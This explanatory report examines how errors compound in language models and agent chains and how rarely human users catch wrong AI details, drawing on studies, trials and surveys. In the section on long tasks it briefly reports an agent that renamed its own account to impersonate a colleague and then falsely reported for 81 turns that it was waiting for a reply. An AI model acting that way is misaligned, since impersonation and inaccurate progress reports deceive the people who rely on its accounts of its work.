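Suppose a company can pay 100 now for a project that yields 12 a year for ten years. Money that arrives later is worth less today, so the company discounts it at 5% a year. The first payment is worth 12/1.05 today, or 11.4, and the tenth is worth 12/1.05^10, or 7.4. All ten together are worth

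12 × (1 − 1.05^−10)/0.05 = 12 × 7.72 = 92.7

That is less than 100, so the company rejects the project. Now suppose a chatbot's summary gets one input wrong and the company calculates correctly from it:

| Error in the summary | Calculated benefits | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | reject |
| Yield of 12.9 instead of 12 | 99.6 | reject |
| Yield of 21 instead of 12 | 162.2 | accept |
| 11 years instead of ten | 99.7 | reject |
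| Discount rate of 3% instead of 5% | 102.4 | accept |

The benefits cover the cost only if the yield is at least 12.95, so an error in the yield changes the decision only if the reported figure reaches that level. A reported yield of 13 would change the decision, but 12.9 would not, and neither would any figure below the true yield. Small errors can also change the decision in combination. A yield of 12.7 alone gives benefits of 98.1 and a discount rate of 4.5% alone gives 95.0, both below the cost, but together they give 100.5, which is above it.

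Once the decision has changed, the size of the error no longer affects the loss. The company loses 7.3 (100 minus 92.7) whether the summary gave 13 or 21. If the true benefits are just below the cost, a small error is enough to change the decision, but the wrong decision costs little.

Small errors matter more in legal deadlines. If an appeal is due on 30 June and the summary gives 1 July, a lawyer who relies on it files one day late and may lose the right to appeal. If the summary gives 29 June instead, the lawyer loses only a day of preparation.

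An error that doesn't affect today's decision can still do harm when someone reuses the figure. If the supplier later cuts the price to 95, the project will look worthwhile in a report that values its benefits at 99.6, although their true value is still 92.7.

### Repeated risk and real dependence

A language model that calculates step by step can add new errors to earlier ones, whereas a spreadsheet only carries a wrong yield through every later line. The new errors may be independent of one another, as in the formula for errors per document, or one may make the next more likely.

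In long addition, errors often behave as if they were independent of one another. *AI-rithmetic* examined one type of carry that occurs in about a fifth of columns, or about 15 times in a 75-digit sum. A model that gave each of these carries the same chance of error often matched how far the AI got before its first mistake. If that chance were 2%, about 26% of 75-digit sums would be wrong.

Accuracy can also fall faster than it would if errors were independent. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested repetitive tasks and fitted a curve in which the error rate per step grows with the length of the task. Across the fitted range, the rate doubles with every 7 to 231 steps added. In ordinary prose, the error rate may instead fall as the text grows. *Beyond Exponential Decay* argues that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context and that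 the rest become more predictable with length.

The addition study and the study of repetitive tasks both measure how long a model goes without a mistake. They don't show how an error affects later steps, because a rising error rate could come from the length of the task alone.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) found that, in a series of small models, a claim was more likely to be unsupported if the claim before it was. The ratio rose from 1.28 in the smallest model to 2.85 in the largest. The ratio also rises when errors after supported claims become rarer, so the increase doesn't mean that larger models make more errors. Some of the association arises because a model knows little about certain topics, so errors cluster there without causing one another. Among answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, the ratios were only 1.08 and 1.71. To show that one error causes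 another, researchers need to plant an error and keep everything else the same.

### A model's own earlier mistakes

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues put 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Both models usually began with "yes" or "no" and then explained the answer. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime and gave 13 × 745 as its factors. When asked in a new conversation whether 13 divides 9677, it correctly answered no. In such separate checks, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false explanations and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

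Many of these false claims therefore came from the wrong first answer rather than from missing knowledge. Asking the models to reason before answering removed all the errors on senators and left at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. The questions were chosen so that a wrong answer would need a false explanation, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) planted the errors themselves. They gave models a list of words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Most models almost always got the first turn right, but even for the best of the first group tested, the chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would take 69 turns.

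To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. They counted turn 100 as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect after a correct history, but they too were less accurate after a faulty one.

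Versions of Qwen3 that reason before each answer did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may explain the result. Removing older turns from the context also helped the other models. Telling models to recheck their previous total worked less well, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

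Reasoning does not protect models in every setting. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each solution before solving it themselves. The table shows accuracy on 13 difficult problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
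|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

The two leading models lost little accuracy, and on some other problem sets they lost none. Weaker models lost accuracy on most tests even when the prompt stated that the solution was wrong. On a number puzzle, their new attempts were also closer in structure to the wrong solution than attempts made from scratch were. These results probably differ from those of Sinha and colleagues because the tasks differ. A model can recalculate a running total without using its old answers, whereas a complete wrong solution contains a method the model can follow.

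In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partly worked school problems that contained a false equation, such as 9 × 4 = 15. Small models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy, while larger ones lost far less, and some corrected the equation. That error is recognisable from the equation alone, but a model can't correct a plausible wrong figure, such as a yield of 12.9 instead of 12, without the source.

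### From one agent to the next

Companies increasingly divide work among several *agents*, language models that each do part of a task and pass on the result. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the simplest chain, in which one model drafts an answer and a second writes the final answer from the draft and its own evidence, such as retrieved passages.

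In 297 of the 2,667 cases (11.1%) where the second model could answer correctly without the draft, it gave a wrong answer after reading it. The highest rate for any combination of model and test was 32%. Because many of the drafts were correct, the rate after a wrong draft must be higher than 11.1%. In 77 of 82 cases that the researchers inspected, the second model had copied the draft's specific wrong answer. Answering a second time doesn't by itself explain the errors, since on database questions GPT-4o-mini abandoned 17 correct answers after seeing the draft, but only two in an equal number of attempts without it.

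Wrong drafts could mislead these models because they did not reliably ignore them, even when told to give priority to their own evidence. But discarding every draft would be worse in many cases. On questions where the draft was right, removing it cut accuracy by about 21 to 25 percentage points.

Longer chains can also make an error harder to recognise. In an example from *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), a researcher agent is the only agent with a company's filings, and it reports the company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. An analyst agent uses the wrong figure to calculate a rise of 8.3%, a writer agent attributes the rise to supply problems, and a reviewer agent approves the text because it is consistent.

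Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong figures in the first agent's output across 140 financial questions, changing sums of money by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. GPT-4o, working without sources, flagged 72.0% of the errors at the first stage but only 50.9% in the final report. A program that compared numbers with reference data found 91.9% at the first stage and 67.1% in the final report. Most of the decline happened before the text reached the reviewer, when the analyst and writer agents turned the original figures into calculations and prose.

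In a separate run, they varied where the program checked the numbers:

| | No check | Check at the end | Check after each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports without planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality of the report, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Early checks clearly helped, but comparing them with the final check is unfair. The final check could find errors but not correct them, because the design put no agent after it. An editor who corrects the finished report might do much better than this final check. Even when the early checks caught an error, in about a third of cases the next agent removed the wrong figure without inserting the right one.

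Even without checks, about 39% of the planted errors disappeared. Some may have disappeared because the writer agent left out the wrong figure, though a percentage calculated from that figure could still be in the text.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) report a more optimistic result in *Hallucination Cascade*. Three agents answered general questions in turn, and each saw the original question and all earlier answers. The hallucination score (0 is best, 1 is worst) fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the third. Of the changes to single claims between one agent and the next, 54.6% were corrections or weakenings, 7.3% made a hallucination worse, and 15.2% were deletions or needless changes. Factual accuracy, however, slipped from 0.789 to 0.769.

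The third answer may have scored better because a different model wrote it, rather than because of the extra review. The averages match exactly if GPT-5.3 always answered first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third. Separating the two explanations would require rotating the models through all three positions.

Scoring can also mistake a correction for an error. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) planted errors, such as a wrong destination, among agents planning a trip. When an agent reported a teammate's mistake, the automatic judge could count the report as a hallucination, so the error would appear to have spread even though an agent had caught it.

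Several agents can outvote an error if they work separately. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave models a false passage relevant to the question. Reading it lowered a single model's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. They then compared a debate among three agents with a majority vote on three independent answers. When one of the three agents had read the passage, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and it was worse on moral questions. When two or three had read it, debate was often better, by up to 24 percentage points when the agents voted after the discussion. Discussion can spread a minority's error, but it can also help a group recover when most of its members start from the same false information.

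### Long tasks and recovery

Errors can also enter a document each time a model edits it. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They asked for an edit and then its reverse, such as splitting a set of accounts by type of expense and then merging the parts. A perfect model would restore the original. After ten round trips, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4 had lost about 25% of the content on average.

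The damage accumulated, but more slowly than a constant rate would predict. GPT 5.4 preserved 94.3% in the first round trip. At that rate it would have kept 56% after ten, but it kept 71.5%. This may be partly because the edits repeated, and a model can't lose the same detail twice. For most models, more than 80% of the loss came from rounds that each lowered the score by at least ten points, while other rounds were nearly perfect, so a clean first edit is weak evidence about the tenth. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after one round trip, but 48% and 64% after ten. Newer models probably lose less, since GPT-4o, released well before GPT 5.4, kept only 14.7%.

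Agents often have the information they need to notice a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* analysed 95 failed runs, using a language model to annotate them. The original error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In an example from another collection, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

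A sample of only failed runs can't show how often agents recover from errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) also included successful runs and found that agents recovered from an average of 71.9% of errors in those runs, compared with 37.8% in unsuccessful ones. This doesn't prove that recovery caused the success, because easier tasks may make both more likely. Agents in successful runs still did not recover from about 28% of their errors, but those errors, like the yield of 12.9, did not change the outcome.

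## Experiments on people: do users notice wrong details?

Readers can still catch a wrong figure by checking it before they act on it. Researchers test how often people do this by giving them AI answers with known errors and comparing their decisions with those of people who got correct answers or no AI help. Some studies record only how much people say they trust an answer, which is weaker evidence because people can doubt an answer and still act on it.

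### A wrong cargo figure

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 online workers in the US to choose vehicles for a delivery business. Each of the five tasks was a choice between two SUVs, and the better one had more cargo space (with the rear seats folded down) for its length. The researchers randomly gave each participant either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on GPT-3.5 that wrote a direct answer.

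In the first four tasks, which involved popular models, the AI tool was usually right. The AI group chose correctly 95% of the time, compared with 92% for the search group, and took about half as long. In the fifth task, the tool tended to give the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up. Only 47% of the AI group chose the right vehicle, compared with 93% of the search group.

The tool's answer depended on how people worded their questions. The 47% who chose the right vehicle were the 24 of 51 people in the AI group who happened to get correct answers, so they had no error to notice. The other 27 got a wrong answer and all chose the wrong vehicle. None of them asked again about a particular vehicle or measurement. Afterwards, the AI group and the other group rated their tools as equally reliable.

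A second experiment, with 120 people and the older GPT-3, had a similar result. In the difficult task, 26% of people chose correctly when the answer contained no warning.

The comparison with ordinary search doesn't show why people accepted the figure, because the AI tool differed from the search engine in several ways. It gave one answer instead of several results, did the arithmetic and did not send people to other websites. The error was also hard to recognise because the figure was a real measurement of the right car, but with the seats in the wrong position.

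### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Professionals might do better because they know the subject. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases.

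Graders who did not know which advice each doctor had seen scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning. The doctors with faulty advice averaged 73.3%, and the others averaged 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points overall and 18.3 points for the leading diagnosis alone.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups got correct advice. If the planted errors didn't affect scores on those cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points in each of the other three. But the trial had no group without AI, so some of the difference may come from the lack of correct advice rather than from being misled by wrong advice. A doctor who ignored a wrong suggestion would still probably score lower than one who received the right diagnosis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice did lower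 accuracy below the unaided level.

Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

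Newer models have not removed the problem. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with errors planted in three of six cases. Doctors who also saw accuracy warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone, so the unwarned doctors had probably missed errors that they could have caught. (A later section covers such warnings.)

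In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 doctors working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The researchers recorded each doctor's own answer before showing one from CORA, an AI system built on Llama 4 Scout that cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. The doctors judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

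Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Whether they followed CORA depended heavily on how they judged the citations:

| The doctor judged that | Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched | Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| at least one passage supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
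| no passage supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The last column suggests that a misused reference is worse than no support. However, the doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have been more willing to see support for it. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign good and bad citations at random, and the 35% comes from only 23 decisions. The result still shows that checking can fail even when it is compulsory. The doctors had the passages in front of them, with relevant sentences highlighted, and in 15 cases they accepted support for a wrong answer and gave up a right one.

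### Reviewers of an AI-written paper

People who look for errors as their main task can miss most of them too. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (*DiscoveryAgent*, 2026) planted errors in a research paper written by their AI system. One group of scientists had the paper and its code, and a second group also had an *audit agent*, an AI tool that searches the full record of the research and can rerun analyses. The second group reported planted errors at nine times the rate of the first.

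The reviewers knew they were looking for mistakes, so inattention can't be the main reason those without the tool found so few. A colleague who reads a draft report for argument and tone would probably find even fewer.

### Longer explanations and random citations

Other experiments change one feature of an answer and keep the rest the same. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. Each participant saw 40 answers and estimated how likely each one was to be right.

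Participants who saw ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They rated a right answer higher than a wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanation. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was, a difference that could easily be chance. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of those questions, so doubt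 alone did not help people who didn't know enough to find a better answer.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) measured trust but not decisions in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw relevant citations, and others saw links taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

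Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. Ding and colleagues conclude that citations increase trust even when they are random, but their evidence for the effect of random citations is weak. In their statistical model, relevant citations add 0.39 points and random ones about 0.13. The 0.13 is derived from two estimates, each with a standard error of about 0.09, so random citations may have no effect.

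Few participants checked the citations. They did so for 9.8% of the answers that had them, and checking meant only hovering over a citation to see its web address. Participants trusted the answers they checked less than the others, but this doesn't show that checking lowers trust, since people may check because they already have doubts. Discovering that a citation was random did not noticeably lower their trust in later answers.

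### Sources, contradictions and expressions of doubt

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured people's decisions in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 American adults eight difficult two-choice questions, each with an answer from an AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. They varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants then answered correctly.

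| Theta's answer came with | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| an explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people follow Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, but the sources in this experiment were a best case because they were real, relevant and mostly accurate. When Theta was wrong, adding an explanation removed most of the sources' benefit.

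Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who were offered sources but opened none. Even after opening a source that probably contradicted Theta's answer, people were still wrong most of the time.

Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations also contradicted themselves. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at about half. Participants still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference.

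In an earlier experiment with 404 people, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested whether it helps when an AI expresses doubt. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. One group had no AI. The other three saw AI answers, half of them wrong, with different expressions of doubt. The estimated shares of correct answers were:

| Group | AI right | AI wrong |
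|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without expressions of doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but…" | 90.2% | 47.8% |

(The no-AI group saw no AI answers. Its two figures are for the same two sets of questions.)

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people recovered almost half of the accuracy they otherwise lost when it was wrong, without losing any of the benefit when it was right. The AI's doubt was poorly matched to its errors, so a better-calibrated system might help more.

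People rely on an answer much more when it is worded confidently. In a test from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants relied on 4% of answers introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% of those with "I'm completely sure it's". When a wrong detail is stated as confidently as the rest of an answer, the wording gives users no reason to doubt it.

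### When the help outweighs the errors

The results of *I'm Not Sure, But…* can be used to estimate when AI answers improve decisions overall. Without expressions of doubt, the AI raised accuracy by 10.6 points when it was right and lowered it by 31.7 points when it was wrong. If the AI is right with probability a, the average change is

10.6a − 31.7(1 − a)

This is positive when a is above about 75%, or above about 58% with first-person doubt. The calculation assumes that people react to each answer the same way no matter how often the AI is wrong.

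Half of the AI's answers in that experiment were wrong, which helps explain why it lowered overall accuracy from 74.2% to 63.9%. Current models usually do much better. GPT-5 answered about 93% of the multiple-choice dermatology questions correctly when Chanda and colleagues tested it without retrieval. If people reacted the same way to an AI with that accuracy, their own accuracy would rise by about eight points on average, but it would still fall by 32 points on questions the AI got wrong.

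Chanda's trial showed such a gain, although the size of the gain is uncertain. Every doctor answered first alone and then with CORA, so reconsidering the question may itself have improved their answers.

Trials that compare AI with ordinary medical resources have had mixed results. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 doctors and found no significant improvement from access to GPT-4. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors using GPT-4 in a later trial made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors made better diagnoses whether they saw the AI's opinion first or used it as a second opinion.

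In the 2026 trial, however, doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone, as they would have if they had caught its errors and accepted its correct answers. They must therefore have missed most of its errors, or overruled correct answers about as often as they fixed wrong ones. The doctors in Chanda's study were likewise no more accurate than CORA alone.

### Why people accept wrong details

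Researchers suggest several mechanisms, which can operate at the same time. One is that people may treat fluent text as a sign of careful work. None of these experiments compared polished and clumsy versions of the same answer. Steyvers and colleagues isolated the effect of length, and Kim, Vaughan and colleagues isolated the effect of adding an explanation, but both changes also add content. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluent language increases automation bias. The mammogram experiment shows that automation bias doesn't require fluent language, because radiologists followed a category presented without any prose.

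People may also be more likely to trust a wrong figure if it looks precise. An exact cargo volume looks measured, while "roughly 1,300 litres" looks like an estimate that needs checking. To test this, researchers would have to show some people an exact wrong figure and others a rounded one. Spatharioti's participants all saw figures in the AI tool's usual form, so we can't tell from their choices whether precision had an effect beyond that of having an answer at all.

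The effort of checking is a better-supported explanation. Links make checking easier, and in the 2025 experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues they reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. But links also make an answer look more credible, so the experiment did not vary effort alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites correlational evidence that people defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify. Effort can't explain everything, since Chanda's doctors still accepted wrong answers when they had already done the checking.

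A quick check can also make a wrong number seem correct. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by AI research agents in which a number came from a different experiment than the one named in the text. Searching the agents' files for the number would have missed 87% to 95% of these errors, because the number was there. Similarly, a quick search for the 4Runner's cargo figure might find it on a page that gives the space with the seats up.

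*I'm Not Sure, But…* measured automation bias fairly directly. People without AI reported doing their own web search for 93% of questions, compared with 19% for people who saw AI answers that expressed no doubt. The problem is older than language models. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases.

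These experiments measure automation bias, but they don't show whether people check less because the advice comes from a machine. People might check a trusted colleague's advice just as little. Testing this would require giving people the same wrong advice, labelled in some cases as a machine's and in others as a colleague's.

### Do rarer errors get less scrutiny?

None of these experiments tested whether readers are more likely to miss any given error when a tool makes fewer errors, but it is plausible. When a tool is right 99 times out of 100, checking every answer seems like a waste of effort, so readers may check less.

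Spatharioti and colleagues placed the difficult task after four easy ones because they expected people to rely on the tool most at that point. Dratsch and colleagues likewise began with ten correct suggestions to make the supposed AI credible. Neither study had a comparison group that had seen earlier errors. Comparing different studies doesn't help much either, because the tasks and participants differ. Still, frequent errors don't guarantee careful checking. People followed Theta's wrong answers even though half of its answers were wrong, but they may not have known how often it was wrong. People can adjust to an error rate only if they find out about it, and Chanda's doctors never learned which of CORA's answers were wrong.

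A better test would give each group a tool with a different error rate, let people discover some of the errors, and then show every group the same wrong answer.

Even if readers check less as error rates fall, fewer errors may still get through. Suppose 10% of details are wrong and readers catch half of the errors, so 5 wrong details in 100 get through. If the error rate falls to 1% and readers stop checking, only 1 in 100 gets through. In this example, less checking could cancel the improvement only if the error rate fell by half or less.

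Readers who check carefully lose more protection against errors when they stop. If a law firm catches 90% of the errors in its drafts and then stops checking, the tool's error rate must fall to a tenth of its old level to keep the number of missed errors the same. All 27 of Spatharioti's participants who got a wrong answer acted on it, so they had no such protection to lose.

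## Surveys and usage data on how often people check

In ordinary work, unlike in experiments, nobody records which AI answers are wrong and who acts on them. Researchers instead ask people how often they check AI answers, or study logs of what they click and type. Surveys can cover many jobs and countries, but they depend on people's memory and honesty. Logs avoid that problem but usually cover only one website or device.

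### What employees admit

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The sample included 32,352 working people. Those who used AI at work answered a set of questions that began "At your work, how often have you…":

| | Never | Rarely | Sometimes to very often |
|---|---|---|---|
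| put less effort into your work knowing you can rely on AI | 28% | 21% | 51% |
| relied on AI output without evaluating the information | 34% | 24% | 42% |
| made mistakes in your work due to AI | 44% | 25% | 31% |

The published summary says that two in three employees (66%) rely on AI output without evaluating it and that over half (56%) have made mistakes due to AI. Both figures include everyone who answered "rarely", so an employee who once pasted an unchecked answer into an email counts as much as one who does so every day. Even the 42% is a share of people, so it doesn't measure what share of AI answers go unchecked.

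The question about mistakes doesn't mention hallucinations. Gillespie and colleagues think the answers probably reflect wrong or invented content, but they note that some employees may have misread correct output.

In a separate set of questions, about half of employees said they engage critically with AI most of the time or always, for example by verifying its output before they use it. This was more common among employees with AI training (53%) than those without (40%). But trained employees were also more likely to report careless or inappropriate use (63% versus 46%), and differences in how often they used AI did not fully explain this. Training may make people overconfident or better at recognising their own lapses, and a single survey can't separate these explanations.

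The survey was anonymous, but people may have underreported behaviour that looks bad, so the true figures could be higher. KPMG, a professional services firm that advises companies on AI, paid for part of the research, although the University of Melbourne team ran it independently. The respondents came from online panels matched to each country's population by age, gender and region, but they may not match it in how they use AI.

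### Critical thinking, one task at a time

People may describe a particular task more accurately than their general habits, so Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, asked about specific tasks in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. They recruited 319 people through the research platform Prolific who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each participant described three tasks, and 936 usable examples remained after cleaning. When asked whether they had done any critical thinking, participants said yes for 555 of these examples (59%).

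The 59% figure doesn't measure how often participants checked facts, because some counted planning what they wanted or rewording a prompt as critical thinking. Lee and colleagues had also shown them examples of critical thinking beforehand, which may have encouraged them to report it.

In their written explanations, 114 of the 319 participants (36%) described comparing the AI's output with outside sources, and 23 (7%) described checking the sources that the AI itself cited. The true numbers are probably higher, because participants answered in their own words and may have left out some checks.

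Of the participants who had not thought critically, 83 said it was because they trusted or relied on the AI, and 55 because the task seemed trivial. Lack of time was a reason for 44, including a sales representative who had to meet a daily quota, and 58 cited obstacles to judging the answer, such as knowing too little about the subject.

Eleven participants said checking wasn't part of their job. One, who used ChatGPT to write marketing campaigns, left verification to another part of the team. That can work if those colleagues know the text is AI-generated, but 57% of the employees in the Melbourne survey said they had hidden their use of AI or presented its output as their own.

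Participants also rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that AI could do the task. Each additional point roughly halved the odds that they reported critical thinking, so one more point would lower a 60% chance to about 43%. Each additional point of confidence in their own ability to do the task raised the odds by about 30%.

These correlations don't necessarily show misplaced trust. People may be most confident in AI on tasks it does well, where less checking is reasonable. To find out, Lee and colleagues would have needed to know which outputs were wrong.

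In 55% of the examples where the question applied, participants said that evaluation and quality checking took less effort with AI than without it. In 16%, they said it took more. Lee and colleagues point out that lower effort could mean either that AI helped people think or that they thought less.

### Surveys from 2026

In a July 2026 survey by TrustRadius, a software review site, 94% of business technology buyers who had used AI said they fact-checked its answers at least some of the time, according to Elite Content Marketer's *AI Hallucination Statistics*.

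That doesn't necessarily contradict the 66% who had relied on AI output without evaluating it. Someone who checks every second answer would say yes to both "Do you ever check?" and "Have you ever not checked?" Both questions produce high numbers, but the share of answers that people check could be almost anything. The groups also differ, since a company's software buyers are spending its money and so have a reason to be careful.

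In a survey by the marketing agency Fractl from the second quarter of 2026, 54% of organizations included fact-checking in their quality control of AI content, according to Elite Content Marketer. Employees at the other organizations may still check on their own initiative, and a formal step doesn't guarantee a careful check.

NP Digital, a marketing agency, surveyed 565 digital marketers in the United States and released the results in February 2026. PPC Land's *Nearly half of marketers encounter AI errors weekly* (2026) reports that 47.1% encountered AI inaccuracies several times a week and that 36.5% said hallucinated or incorrect AI content had already been published. The most common published problem was inappropriate or "brand-unsafe" content (53.9%), followed by false or hallucinated information (43.5%). If the last two figures are shares of the marketers who reported a published error,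 about 16% of the whole sample had seen false information published.

These errors got through even though 70% of the marketers surveyed spent between one and five hours a week fact-checking AI output, according to BriefGlance's *The Hidden Cost of AI* (2026). We can't tell whether that is thorough without knowing how much output they checked, since an hour is plenty for one short article but very little for twenty.

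### Errors that nobody reports

All these surveys can count only the errors that someone noticed. A Deloitte report from September 2025 found that 33% of Americans who use generative AI had experienced inaccurate or misleading output, according to EMARKETER's *One in 3 genAI users encounter inaccuracies or misleading outputs*. If just one answer in 100 contained an error, and the errors were independent, a user who asked 300 questions would have a 95% chance of receiving at least one error. Some of the other 67% may have used AI only a few times, but many have probably seen errors without recognising them, as most participants did in the experiments with planted or known mistakes.

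People who check AI output carefully can report more errors than people who don't, even when their tools are equally accurate. If two employees each receive ten wrong figures in a year, one who checks might find eight, while one who doesn't might learn of only one, when a customer complains. In a survey, the first would report eight errors and the second would report one. A rise in reported errors from one year to the next could mean that AI has become less accurate, that people use it more, or that they have become better at spotting mistakes.

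### What users click and type

Browsing logs don't depend on people remembering what they did. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing data from 900 American adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 18% produced an AI summary above the results. Users clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one.

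Users also clicked an ordinary search result less often when there was a summary (8% of visits) than when there wasn't (15%). They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one.

PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025) reports that Google dismissed the study as having "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". Google has an interest in the matter, but there are good reasons to treat the comparison with caution. Only 8% of searches with one or two words produced a summary, compared with 53% of searches with ten or more. Someone who types a company's name probably wants to click through to its website, whereas someone who types a full question may want only an answer. The summary may therefore not explain the whole drop from 15% to 8%.

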